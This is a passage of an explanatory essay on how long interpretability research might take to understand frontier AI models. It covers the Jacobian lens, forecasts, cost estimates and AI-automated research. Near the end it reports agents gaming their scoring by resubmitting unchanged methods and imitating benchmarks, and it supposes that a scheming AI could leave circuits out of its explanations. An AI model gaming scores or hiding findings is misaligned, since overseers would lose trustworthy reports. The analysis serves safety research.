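In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a less resource-intensive method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It ranks the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later.

To build it, the researchers measure how a tiny change to the activations in one layer would change the activations in the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts. The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular context and leaves a single table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read a set of activations h, they calculate:

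**word scores = W × normalise(J × h)**

The model multiplies its final activations by W to get a score for each token. Reading a layer with the lens takes only one extra multiplication, so researchers can apply the lens to far more text than they can a verbalizer.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. The model copied the sentence correctly, and partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another experiment, the model chose a sport and was about to name soccer. When the researchers swapped the lens's direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model said "Rugby".

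Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these contents to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of the brain. It gives the example that people can report a deliberate plan but not how their brain keeps them upright.

One of the team's results casts doubt on the share of variation explained as a measure of understanding. The researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. But when they used the lens part to replace the concept the model had chosen, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they used the remainder. An autoencoder that explained 80 per cent of the variation could therefore miss the small part that determines what the model reports.

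The lens misses most of what is in the activations. What it can list accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in any layer, and its output in roughly the first third of the model was mostly unreadable. It can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two unrelated words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to fill this gap by scoring whole phrases against an activation. The lens also can't show how concepts relate to each other. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", the reader can't tell whether the model is counting a spider's legs or representing eight spiders.

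The most important gap for safety is that well-practised computations can bypass the lens. For example, the model can break a line of text at the right width without the character count appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become just as automatic if training reinforced it enough, and they don't claim that watching the lens would be enough to catch it.

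### People, money and bigger models

Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers in 2020 to a few hundred in 2025, according to Wiblin and Nanda. In a 2025 count of AI safety organisations, the ten classed mainly as interpretability groups had about 120 full-time staff in total, 40 of them at Anthropic, and none of the groups was dated to before 2021. That total excludes interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and many at universities.

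Funding figures are scarcer. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1 per cent as many people as the work of making AI more capable, and 0.01 per cent as much funding. If that is right, each interpretability researcher had about a tenth as much money, which matters in a field where large dictionaries can require more computation than the models they describe. About ten years earlier, the two had told a major philanthropic foundation that it should spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way, but it didn't. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* calls for federal grants, prizes and tax credits but doesn't propose an amount. It also says the government first needs a clearer idea of which frontier companies are doing enough of this research.

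The models have grown too. When the *Circuits* articles began to appear in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters, about 25,000 times as many as InceptionV1. Researchers can now use their tools on the newest models, but those models also do more. GPT-3 could read about 2,000 tokens at a time, whereas auditors now often deal with transcripts so long that running a verbalizer on every token is impractical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit at around ten thousand tokens.

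Each new model also makes some earlier work obsolete. Anthropic's main published studies moved from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, without coming close to a full explanation of any of them. Some tools carry over between closely related models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reused autoencoders on lightly retrained versions of the same model, and quality fell noticeably only for the largest one. A model trained from scratch arranges its activations differently, so researchers would normally have to train new tools for it. A pause would at least let them work on the same models for several years.

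### Why the trend has no end date

These results are a poor basis for predicting when researchers will fully understand a frontier model. Plotting the size of the models studied would give a smooth-looking curve, but size has already reached the frontier and doesn't measure how well anyone understands the models. The share of a model explained has no agreed unit, and plotting it by Gao's strictest tests would give a flat line at zero.

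The biggest advances also came from new methods with different purposes. Dictionaries list features, circuit graphs connect them, and verbalizers describe the state of a layer. A dictionary from 2023 and a verbalizer from 2026 therefore shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line. Nobody can predict when someone will invent the next method, or whether it will bring a complete account any closer.

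Some of the past speed came from recruiting at a rate that can't continue for long. If the field grew from five people to 200 in five years, the same growth rate would require 8,000 people five years later.

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it could tackle the big problems in AI. If the progress so far took five years, then at a constant rate the rest would take about 245 years on the optimistic figure and 25,000 on the pessimistic one. If total progress doubled every year instead, the rest would take about six years on the optimistic figure and twelve on the pessimistic one. The record since 2020 is too short, and too inconsistently measured, to show which of these growth patterns the field is following.

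## How many years do researchers say it would take?

Published answers range from 2028 to never. Much of the spread comes from different goals, because a scan that catches most faults requires far less than an account of every part of a model.

### A scanner in the early 2030s

Amodei made the best-known forecast in April 2025. He wrote that he "would bet strongly" that interpretability, on its current trajectory, will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He calls this an "MRI for AI". Developers would scan a finished model and have a high probability of finding problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. They would then retrain the model and scan it again.

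A hospital MRI can find a tumour without explaining how every cell works. Elsewhere in the essay he describes the long-term aim as an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, but he is betting only on diagnosis.

He had two main reasons for optimism. By April 2025, researchers could to some extent trace the steps of a model's reasoning and identify millions of concepts inside it, neither of which they could do a year earlier. Anthropic had also run an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but those teams knew there was a fault to find. When researchers examine an ordinary model and find nothing, their tools may have missed a fault.

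In the same essay, he estimates how late the scanner might be. If a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and the scanner arrives between 2030 and 2035, the gap is three to nine years. A pause meant to close it would have to last about that long, assuming research continued at the same speed. The gap could be smaller, since 2026 was the earliest date he thought possible for such systems.

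Anthropic set a nearer goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Nobody has a list of all the problems a model could have, so it is hard to say when a tool detects most of them. As of October 2026, the company has less than three months left if "by 2027" means by the start of the year, or about fifteen months if it means by the end.

Anthropic's studies from 2026 suggest that interpretability tools can't yet reliably detect problems in models. AI agents with a verbalizer could find the cause of odd behaviour that researchers had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but verbalizers trained on a later layer never mentioned the cause. The team that built the Jacobian lens doesn't claim that watching it would be enough to catch a harmful habit. Nobody can score the longer forecast before 2030.

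### A founder's prediction for 2028

The earliest date given for anything like full understanding is 2028. It comes from Eric Ho, the founder and chief executive of Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. At the end of Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast recorded soon after Amodei's essay appeared, the host, Sonya Huang, asked Ho whether we would ever confidently understand the features, circuits, patterns and weights of a neural network, and if so, in what year. Ho thought we could, and said that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out".

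Huang's introduction presents this as a prediction that we will "fully decode" neural networks by 2028, but Ho was less specific. He said the answer might not consist of features and circuits, and might require a new idea of a model's basic units of computation. The question also didn't mention frontier models. Researchers already understand the network that does clock arithmetic quite well, so the prediction could be nearly true or far too optimistic, depending on the size of the network.

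There are other reasons not to rely on the date. Ho's company benefits if investors and customers believe that success is close, and Huang joked that 2028 would be just in time for Ho's next round of funding. Before giving his predictions, Ho joked that in 2035 he would look back on how wrong they were. He also said in the same conversation that existing maps of models are partial and flawed, and that his team could not yet edit a model precisely without side effects.

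He was more cautious in Goodfire's essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, where he calls the timeline uncertain, says success isn't guaranteed, and admits nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can ever be explained. He also lists the breakthroughs still needed, including ways to decode attention and to connect what a model represents with what it computes. The essay probably reflects his considered view better than his answer in a quick-fire round.

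Lee Sharkey, who works at Goodfire, helped develop the method of taking a model's weights apart, which is one candidate for the new idea Ho has in mind. A model with a trillion parameters is about 15,000 times as large as the language model that researchers had taken apart by 2026. To reach that size by the end of 2028, about 27 months away, researchers would have to double the size of the model they can take apart about every two months, and their results would also have to become much more accurate.

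### Estimates without a date

The two fractions that Yudkowsky and Soares give in If Anyone Builds It measure progress towards different goals. Their guess of 1/50 to 1/5,000 is for tackling the big problems in AI, while their figure of less than 1/1,000 is for the Deep Blue standard. If the optimistic end of the first guess is right, tackling the big problems would take less than a twentieth of the understanding that the Deep Blue standard requires. So even two of the field's best-known pessimists allow that a very incomplete account might help a great deal, though they don't think that reading an AI's thoughts would by itself let anyone control what it wants.

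They decline to turn the fractions into years. They write that each generation of models is much more complex than the last, so it's "hard to see interpretability ever catching up at the current pace". In 2023, one of the sceptics in the debate by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues similarly judged the field "quite far from ambitious success" because its explanations accounted for so little of a model's performance. The sceptic added that a new field that is far from useful can still gradually become useful.

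Neel Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, but he gave no number of years either. His own goal is much more modest. According to Wiblin's summary, detecting 90 per cent of the concepts a model uses, 90 per cent of the time, should help people muddle through when combined with other safeguards.

Suppose a tool could not detect 10 per cent of concepts at all, and detected each of the others 90 per cent of the time. If a hidden aim were no harder to detect than anything else, and the tool had three chances to detect it, the probability of missing it would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³, or just over 10 per cent. Almost all of that comes from the concepts the tool can't detect, so more attempts would hardly help. Only a tool that could detect more concepts, or a different kind of safeguard, would reduce it much.

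Leo Gao defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, but he doesn't give a date. He thinks that with better ways to measure progress, researchers could get to an interpretable GPT-1, and that studying it would teach them how to make an interpretable GPT-2. OpenAI released GPT-1, his next milestone, in 2018, seven years before he wrote the post.

One reply to Gao argues that a line of research should count as promising if it "could lead somewhere" with "10 years of effort, plus maybe lots of AI labour", so the figure isn't a forecast. The commenter thinks full understanding might still arrive in time, partly because powerful AI may be more than a few years away. Another reply proposes starting again with one-layer models and understanding them fully before moving on to two layers, four layers and so on. Seven doublings would lead from one layer to 128,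 roughly the depth of a very large model, but the reply doesn't include an estimate of how long each would take. Bricken and colleagues' best dictionary for a one-layer language model left about 5 per cent of the loss unrecovered.

The table puts the main estimates next to the goals their authors had in mind.

| Who | When | Finish line | Time or distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2025 | Reliably detecting most model problems | By 2027 |
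| Amodei | April 2025 | A reliable diagnostic scan of very advanced AI | 2030 to 2035 |
| Ho | Mid-2025 | Confident understanding of a neural network | 2028 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Tackling the big problems in AI | 1/50 to 1/5,000 of the way |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Knowing what every number means | Less than 1/1,000 of the way |
| Nanda | July 2025 | Deep and reliable understanding before human-level AI | Probably not in time |
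| A reply to Gao | December 2025 | Research that "could lead somewhere" | Ten years, perhaps with much AI labour |
| Another reply to Gao | December 2025 | One person who can answer any question about a model | Unattainable |

Many of these people could be right at the same time. A useful scanner could arrive in 2032, full understanding could come too late to matter, and there might never be one person who can keep the whole account in mind. Even the sharpest contrast, between Ho's date and the fraction of less than 1/1,000, comes partly from different goals, because Ho doesn't say that anyone will know what every number means.

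Amodei and the researchers who gave the two fractions really disagree about speed, since a scanner that reliably catches deception would presumably help with the big problems in AI. Researchers also disagree about whether some of the goals can be reached at all. If AI Frontiers is right that a model's behaviour may not compress into an explanation people can use, the number of years doesn't matter for full reverse engineering, although it would still matter for a scanner.

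### What people will bet on

Forecasters have bet on a few narrower questions on Manifold, a website where people mostly use play money. The 2026 prices are more recent than any estimate in the table, but less informative than one might hope.

In the most popular of these questions, Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern…?*, Yudkowsky asks whether anyone will have found, inside a large language model, even one kind of mental representation that AI researchers and cognitive scientists didn't know about in 2006. He will judge the answer himself. He has in mind something that would help explain how a model can talk like a person, which no earlier program could do. Finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower wouldn't count, because AI pioneers could represent such facts in their own programs. Finding a map with spatial coordinates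 wouldn't count either.

In May 2026 traders put the chance at 26 per cent. That is low for a goal so far short of full understanding, though the price partly reflects guesses about how strict Yudkowsky will be. The finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance would probably fail his test, because planning was a standard topic in AI long before 2006. Researchers could correctly explain many steps of this kind and still not know why language models can do things that older programs couldn't.

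A second question, Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, looks closer to what we want to know. It stood at 33 per cent in April 2026. Under its rules, however, it resolves only when researchers widely agree that GPT-2 is fully understood, which, as a commenter pointed out, is a different question from the one in the title. The 33 per cent could therefore mean that a third of the work is done, or that there is a one-in-three chance of finishing it before the market closes in 2055. Either way, it is weak evidence, because the market had only eight traders.

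A third question, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), has already resolved. It was about a list of 200 open problems that Nanda published in December 2022. Despite its title, the question counted problems that someone had worked on, whether or not they had solved them. The count was 12 when the question was created in July 2023, and 28, or 14 per cent, when it resolved in January 2025. At that rate, about 11 more problems a year, people would have worked on all 200 by about 2040. The count may be too low, because people may have worked on some problems without anyone updating the list.

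### From a fraction to a number of years

The guess that 1/50 to 1/5,000 of the work is done gives very different dates depending on how the rate of progress changes. If the first 1/50 took five years, the rest would take 245 years at a constant rate. Amodei dates the field's early era from 2014, and if the first 1/50 took ten years, the rest would take 490.

A constant rate is probably too pessimistic for a field that has been adding people and inventing methods. If total progress doubles at regular intervals, the formula is:

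**years left = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ fraction completed)**

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from the fraction to 1. It is about 5.6 for 1/50, because 2^5.6 is roughly 50, and about 12.3 for 1/5,000. If the fraction doubles every two years, the work would take about another 11 years starting from 1/50 and 25 years starting from 1/5,000.

| Assumption | From 1/50 | From 1/5,000 |
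|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, five years of work so far | 245 years | About 25,000 years |
| Constant rate, ten years of work so far | 490 years | About 50,000 years |
| Progress doubles every four years | 23 years | 49 years |
| Progress doubles every two years | 11 years | 25 years |
| Progress doubles every two years, and the task doubles every three | 34 years | 74 years |

If progress keeps doubling, it matters little which fraction is right. The two differ by a factor of a hundred, which is only 6.6 doublings. The length of the wait therefore depends more on the doubling time than on how far the field has come.

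The last row is an attempt to account for the complaint that models keep getting more complex. If the task doubles every three years, that growth cancels two-thirds of the field's progress. If it doubled every two years, the work would never be finished. In this invented case, a pause that held the models fixed would cut the wait from 34 years to 11, even if interpretability research didn't speed up. That saving would disappear if the research slowed down without better models to help with it.

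We can also use the formula to work out how fast progress would have to be for a forecast to come true. If the field is 1/50 of the way to a working scanner, progress would have to double every 11 to 21 months to get there in five to ten years. If it is 1/5,000 of the way, progress would have to double every five to ten months. To reach the Deep Blue standard by the end of 2028, progress would have to double about every four months, assuming the field was 1/1,000 of the way there in mid-2025.

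For comparison, growing from five researchers to 200 in five years means doubling about every 11 months. If each researcher's contribution had stayed the same, that growth would be just about enough for the easiest of these cases. As recruitment slowed, better methods or AI labour would have to provide a growing share of the acceleration.

The answers are less exact than they look, because the fractions are guesses and nobody has defined what it would mean to understand a model twice as well.

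### Counting the hours

We can avoid the fractions by counting a model's parts and multiplying by the time it takes to reverse-engineer each one. Roelof Botha, who interviewed Ho alongside Huang for Sequoia Capital, compared interpretability to the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003. The genome project was easier to plan, because biologists knew roughly how many letters they had to read and how to read them. But they couldn't tell from the finished sequence what each stretch of DNA does. Botha recalled that they had dismissed much of it as junk, and some of that turned out to control other genes.

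For a model with one trillion parameters, an estimate needs at least these assumptions:

1. The model has a billion features. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, and the earlier estimate based on rare concepts gave a billion for a single layer. The lists that researchers made for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are far shorter.
2. Software labels every feature, and a person spends one minute checking each label.
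3. The model has five million circuits. Amodei expects "millions" but doesn't say how many.
4. One researcher explains one circuit in an eight-hour day. This is roughly what Gao and his colleagues needed for simple circuits in models they had trained to be easy to read.
5. A team of 150 people works on this one model, each for 2,000 hours a year. Ho guesses that the whole world has fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers.

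The calculation omits the parameter count because nobody has a reliable formula for estimating the number of features or circuits from it. A model this large probably has more than a billion features.

Checking the features would take 16.7 million hours, or about 8,300 person-years. Most of that time would be spent looking at examples, since reading a billion ten-word labels at 250 words a minute would take only 333 person-years. The circuits would take 40 million hours, or 20,000 person-years. The total is about 28,000 person-years, which would take the team roughly 190 years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

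| Change | Person-years | Years for 150 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28,000 | 190 |
| People check only one feature in 100 | 20,000 | 130 |
| Each feature takes ten minutes | 103,000 | 690 |
| The model has one million circuits | 12,000 | 82 |
| The model has 50 million circuits | 208,000 | 1,400 |
| Each circuit takes a month (20 working days) | 408,000 | 2,700 |
| Each circuit takes a year | 5 million | 33,000 |

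The estimate depends most on the time per circuit, because its plausible range is so wide. A day is close to the minimum, but researchers could not explain the small networks that do modular multiplication for years. The average for a large language model could be anywhere between these cases. The number of features would matter less if they come in families, as Olah hopes, because people could then check a sample from each family and leave the rest to software.

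More researchers would shorten the time if they could divide the work. With 8,000 researchers and the other assumptions unchanged, the estimate falls to three and a half years. The field would reach that size in another five years if it kept growing at its past rate. AI systems could have an equally large effect if they did most of the explaining. A better method could make the calculation obsolete, since it assumes the work proceeds at the speed of current methods.

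The estimate also leaves out the time needed to combine the explanations. Five million circuits form 12.5 trillion pairs, and spending one second on each would take 1.7 million person-years, about 60 times the original estimate. The circuits in most pairs presumably don't interact, but researchers would have to know which pairs they could safely skip, and because of self-repair, a part can look irrelevant until another part fails. If only one pair in a thousand needed attention, at a minute each, the extra work would still take about 104,000 person-years, nearly four times the original estimate.

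## Could AI systems do most of the work?

AI systems already label features, search for circuits and run experiments on them. They work faster and more cheaply than people, but they make too many mistakes for anyone to accept the results unchecked. How much of the estimated 28,000 person-years they could save therefore depends largely on how long the checking takes.

### Labelling features

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 based on the neuron's activations on passages of text. GPT-4 then simulated the activations from the label alone, as in the label test described earlier, and software scored how well the simulated activations matched the real ones.

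No person has to write or grade the label. If the label is "Texas and its cities" but the neuron also responds to "Oklahoma", the simulation predicts no activation at that word and the score falls.

The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, as OpenAI acknowledged, and GPT-4's labels were worse than those people wrote. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels, and when a more capable model wrote them, so the labels should get somewhat better as models improve.

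*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* put the same labels through two stricter tests. The first was whether a neuron is active on all text about the labelled concept and no other text. The second was whether changing the neuron changes what the model does with the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the effect the labels implied. Single neurons are hard to label because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have since trained models specifically to write and test labels, which gives better results at low cost.

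### Finding circuits and explaining them

Software can already find many of the parts of a model that matter for a given behaviour. A 2023 program called ACDC interferes with the connections between parts and deletes those that make little difference to the output. Newer methods estimate the importance of each connection without testing them one by one, so they can handle larger models. But a person still has to choose the behaviour, and the resulting diagram doesn't show what each part does.

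*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could supply the missing explanations. An agent here is a language model that can run code and use the results to decide what to do next. The study used 84 tiny transformers that other researchers had built from short programs, which showed the correct role of each of the 163 components across these networks. For example, one network computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Given c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its first component marks each x, and its second averages the marks.

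The agent knew which components mattered and saw some inputs and outputs, but had no description of the task. For each component, it inspected the activations, proposed a role, and wrote and ran an experiment to test the proposal. If the experiment refuted it, the agent tried again, up to three times in all.

| Language model | Right category for a component | Right account of the task | Code that ran without error |
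|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always chose the most common of the five categories would have scored 44 per cent (72 of the 163 components). No model averaged more than 0.59 out of 1 on written descriptions of what each component does.

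The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but had most of their problems when testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its attempts to run code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, though its experiments were weaker. The team also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without requiring it to follow the three stages. It intervened on the network in only 15 of them, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. Yet it named the task correctly as often as the agent that had to follow the stages. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent has looked inside the network, and newer models that write better code could also answer without doing so.

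Khan and colleagues then tested the models on a ten-component circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and the other two partly correct. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions for the tiny networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer just because the component's activations contained signs of the answer.

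Using real models also makes the agents harder to grade. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that people had already explained. For each component, the agent made about 14 requests for experimental results or other information, but it matched the published explanations no better than the same model when given a fixed set of results and asked to answer once. Claude had also memorised the Mary and John circuit, down to the roles of particular heads. To test whether it was relying on memory, the team scrambled the experimental results it received by increasing amounts. Its accuracy fell sharply once the results were more than 70 per cent noise, so it was relying at least partly on the evidence.

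The published answers weren't always reliable either. Researchers had described one head as attending to the previous word, but in 150 ordinary texts that word received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately than the researchers did would have lost marks.

AI might eventually read weights directly. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, by Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues, found that GPT-6 Astra could interpret and modify a network's raw weights given as text. Willison repeated one of the paper's examples with a much smaller model on his laptop. At roughly five tokens per weight, an input of a million tokens would hold 200,000 weights, slightly fewer than there are in the network that does clock arithmetic. A trillion-parameter model would fill five million such inputs, and what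 the AI learned from each would still have to be connected.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The most impressive recent results in automated safety research didn't involve reverse engineering. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to train small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks.

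Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method, spend about half an hour training the model on one processor, and send the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method got zero unless it improved all of them. The researchers hid another benchmark from the agents.

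The leading methods improved the hidden score for all ten problems, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also worked on seven of the problems, each with up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score and the human ideas closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because they could revise their methods after each result while the people submitted theirs once. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it.

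None of this required the agents to explain how a model works. Some of their methods against jailbreaks relied on an earlier interpretability discovery, a direction in the activations linked to refusing requests, but the agents weren't trying to make such discoveries themselves. The study is good evidence that agents make fast progress when a computer can score each attempt within an hour or so. In a 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents also outperformed people on another scored problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

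Researchers disagree about whether interpretability could be scored as easily. A May 2026 blog post, *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, gives it five out of five for feedback quality, the highest mark among ten fields, and ranks it second overall, behind research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. The post's main reason is that a program can change a direction in a model's activations and measure whether the output changes as expected.

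That works for a claim about one direction, but it can't show what a feature list has left out. Every existing method still scores zero on the stricter tests of full understanding. The post's author calls the ranking rough and expects new methods to need some human insight. One commenter thinks comprehensive reverse engineering may be easier to automate than other important parts of alignment research, but doubts that current models can make novel advances in it. Another predicts that people will first have to make a breakthrough that turns the remaining work into tasks a computer can verify.

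### The limit set by the human share

Suppose a project would take people 30 years, and AI can do part of it faster. If people and AI take turns, the new duration is:

**years with AI = 30 × (human share + AI share ÷ speed-up)**

If AI does 90 per cent of the work 100 times faster, the 30-year project takes about 3.3 years (30 × (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 100)). If AI does only half the work at that speed, the project takes about 15 years.

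| Share of the work AI does | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5 years | 15.2 years | 15 years |
| 90% | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 3 years |
| 99% | 3.3 years | 7 months | 4 months |

A project would take the same time whether AI did 99 per cent of the work ten times faster than humans, or 90 per cent of it a hundred times faster, with humans doing the rest. Once AI is fairly fast, giving it more of the human tasks saves much more time than speeding it up further.

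People would probably spend most of their time checking the AI's work. In the earlier estimate, 150 people needed about 190 years to explain a model with a billion features and five million circuits. Suppose AI explained every circuit, and people spent ten minutes checking each explanation and checked only one in a hundred feature labels. The same team would then need about 3.3 years. If each circuit took an hour to check, the team would need 17 years.

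Cost is less of an obstacle. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. At eight hours per circuit, five million circuits would cost $160 million in AI fees or $6 billion in wages, though the AI figure excludes the cost of the computers needed for the experiments.

### Who checks the explanations?

The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. People usually rely on both. A mathematician may accept a colleague's proof partly because she followed the argument and partly because she knows he is careful. The process is hard to evaluate when the researcher is an AI, because showing that the AI is honest could require the understanding that people are asking it to provide. A scheming AI could omit the most important circuit from its account.

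An honest AI could also mislead people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) predicts that automated research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Training rewards work that reviewers approve, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at noticing. These mistakes may also differ from the ones humans make, and some arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate.

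They also point out that copies of similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1 per cent of five million explanations are wrong, and each of three AI checkers misses a tenth of the errors. About 50 errors get past all three if the checkers miss errors independently, but 5,000 do if they all miss the same ones.

Some claims need much less trust, because ordinary software can test them.

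| Claim | What software can test | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| A label fits a feature | Whether activations predicted from the label match the real ones | Which text to test it on |
| A circuit explains a behaviour | Whether permitted swaps of activations leave the behaviour unchanged | Which behaviours matter, and how close a match is enough |
| Two attention heads do the same job | Whether swapping their weights leaves the output nearly unchanged | Whether the test prompts are varied enough |
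| A network is at least 95% accurate | Whether each step of a formal proof is valid | Whether accuracy is the right thing to prove |
| A feature list omits nothing dangerous | Only parts of the claim, such as how well the list rebuilds activations | What counts as dangerous, and whether the remainder matters |
| The model is safe to release | Individual pieces of evidence | Whether the evidence is enough |

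Haklay and colleagues proposed the weight-swapping test because it doesn't depend on a published answer. They used it to score groups of heads that supposedly do the same job. The experts' groups scored higher than random groups on all five tasks tested, and the agent's groups scored between the two on average.

The software that swaps activations or weights can be simple enough for a person to inspect, so people can trust the result without trusting the AI that proposed the explanation. Tests of labels are less secure because they rely on another language model to make the predictions. It would be sensible for people to turn their definition of a good explanation into a test, and for AI to search for explanations that pass.

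But a search by AI will also find explanations that exploit flaws in the test, like the absurd descriptions that earned an autoencoder a high score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 automated attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In ten cases, an agent created training data that imitated the benchmarks. None of the cheats became a reported result. At the same rate, five million explanations would include 120,000 cheats. The cheating monitor was based on the same model as the agents, and nobody knows how many cases it missed.

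### An early pause or a late one?

Researchers would have stronger AI assistants if a pause began later, but the models they had to explain would also be more complex and more dangerous, and might include the assistants themselves.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, argues that how a pause is managed matters much more than how long it lasts. If a government imposed one late, he would prefer a single year with someone like Buck Shlegeris in charge to three years under the average head of an AI lab. He expects AI to do most of the safety research, so the pace would depend on how capable a model people could trust and how well they could understand the model's findings. Good managers would use the most capable models that weren't misaligned, monitor them closely, and move to stronger ones as the research made that safer. He thinks research could go more than ten times faster under good managers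 than under bad ones.

Kwa invented a speed-up and a yearly risk of existential catastrophe for each of three generations of AI, to illustrate the choice the managers would face. The last three columns show the results of applying his numbers to the 30-year project.

| AI | Speed-up | Risk per year | Time to finish | Total risk | Work done in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10 times | 0.2% | 3 years | 0.6% | 10 years' worth |
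| Middle | 20 times | 1% | 18 months | 1.5% | 20 years' worth |
| Strongest | 40 times | 5% | 9 months | 3.8% | 40 years' worth |

Under Kwa's invented numbers, the weakest AI would be the safest choice if the pause could last three years, but only the strongest would finish within one. A longer pause would therefore let managers use safer assistants. Kwa agrees that length has value but thinks a pause ten times as long would take immense political effort.

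His critics doubt that AI will become very useful for safety research before it becomes dangerous. Kwa thinks current evidence mostly rules this worry out, because models' skills in areas such as programming and mathematics have improved faster than their behaviour has worsened. One critic replied that the harmlessness of current AI is little evidence that a system able to double the speed of alignment research would be harmless. Another expects a late pause of fixed length to end in disaster however well it is managed. On that view, a three-year pause is worth three times as much as a one-year pause only because people would live longer.

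An early pause also looks better if people have to do the safety research, a possibility Kwa lists as one way he could be wrong. Waiting for stronger AI would then help little and leave people with a harder model to explain. The evidence is mixed on whether reverse engineering has to be done by people. Agents can already do much of the routine work, but they are weakest at testing their own explanations, and nobody has shown that they can invent the methods the field still lacks.

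The forecast *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that most research on making AI more capable will become ten times faster before safety research does, because its results are easier to measure. The author spent only about a week on the question and stresses the uncertainty. If the prediction is right, developers who waited for AI that could speed up interpretability tenfold would already be improving their models about ten times faster than before by the time it arrived, and would have little time left to stop.

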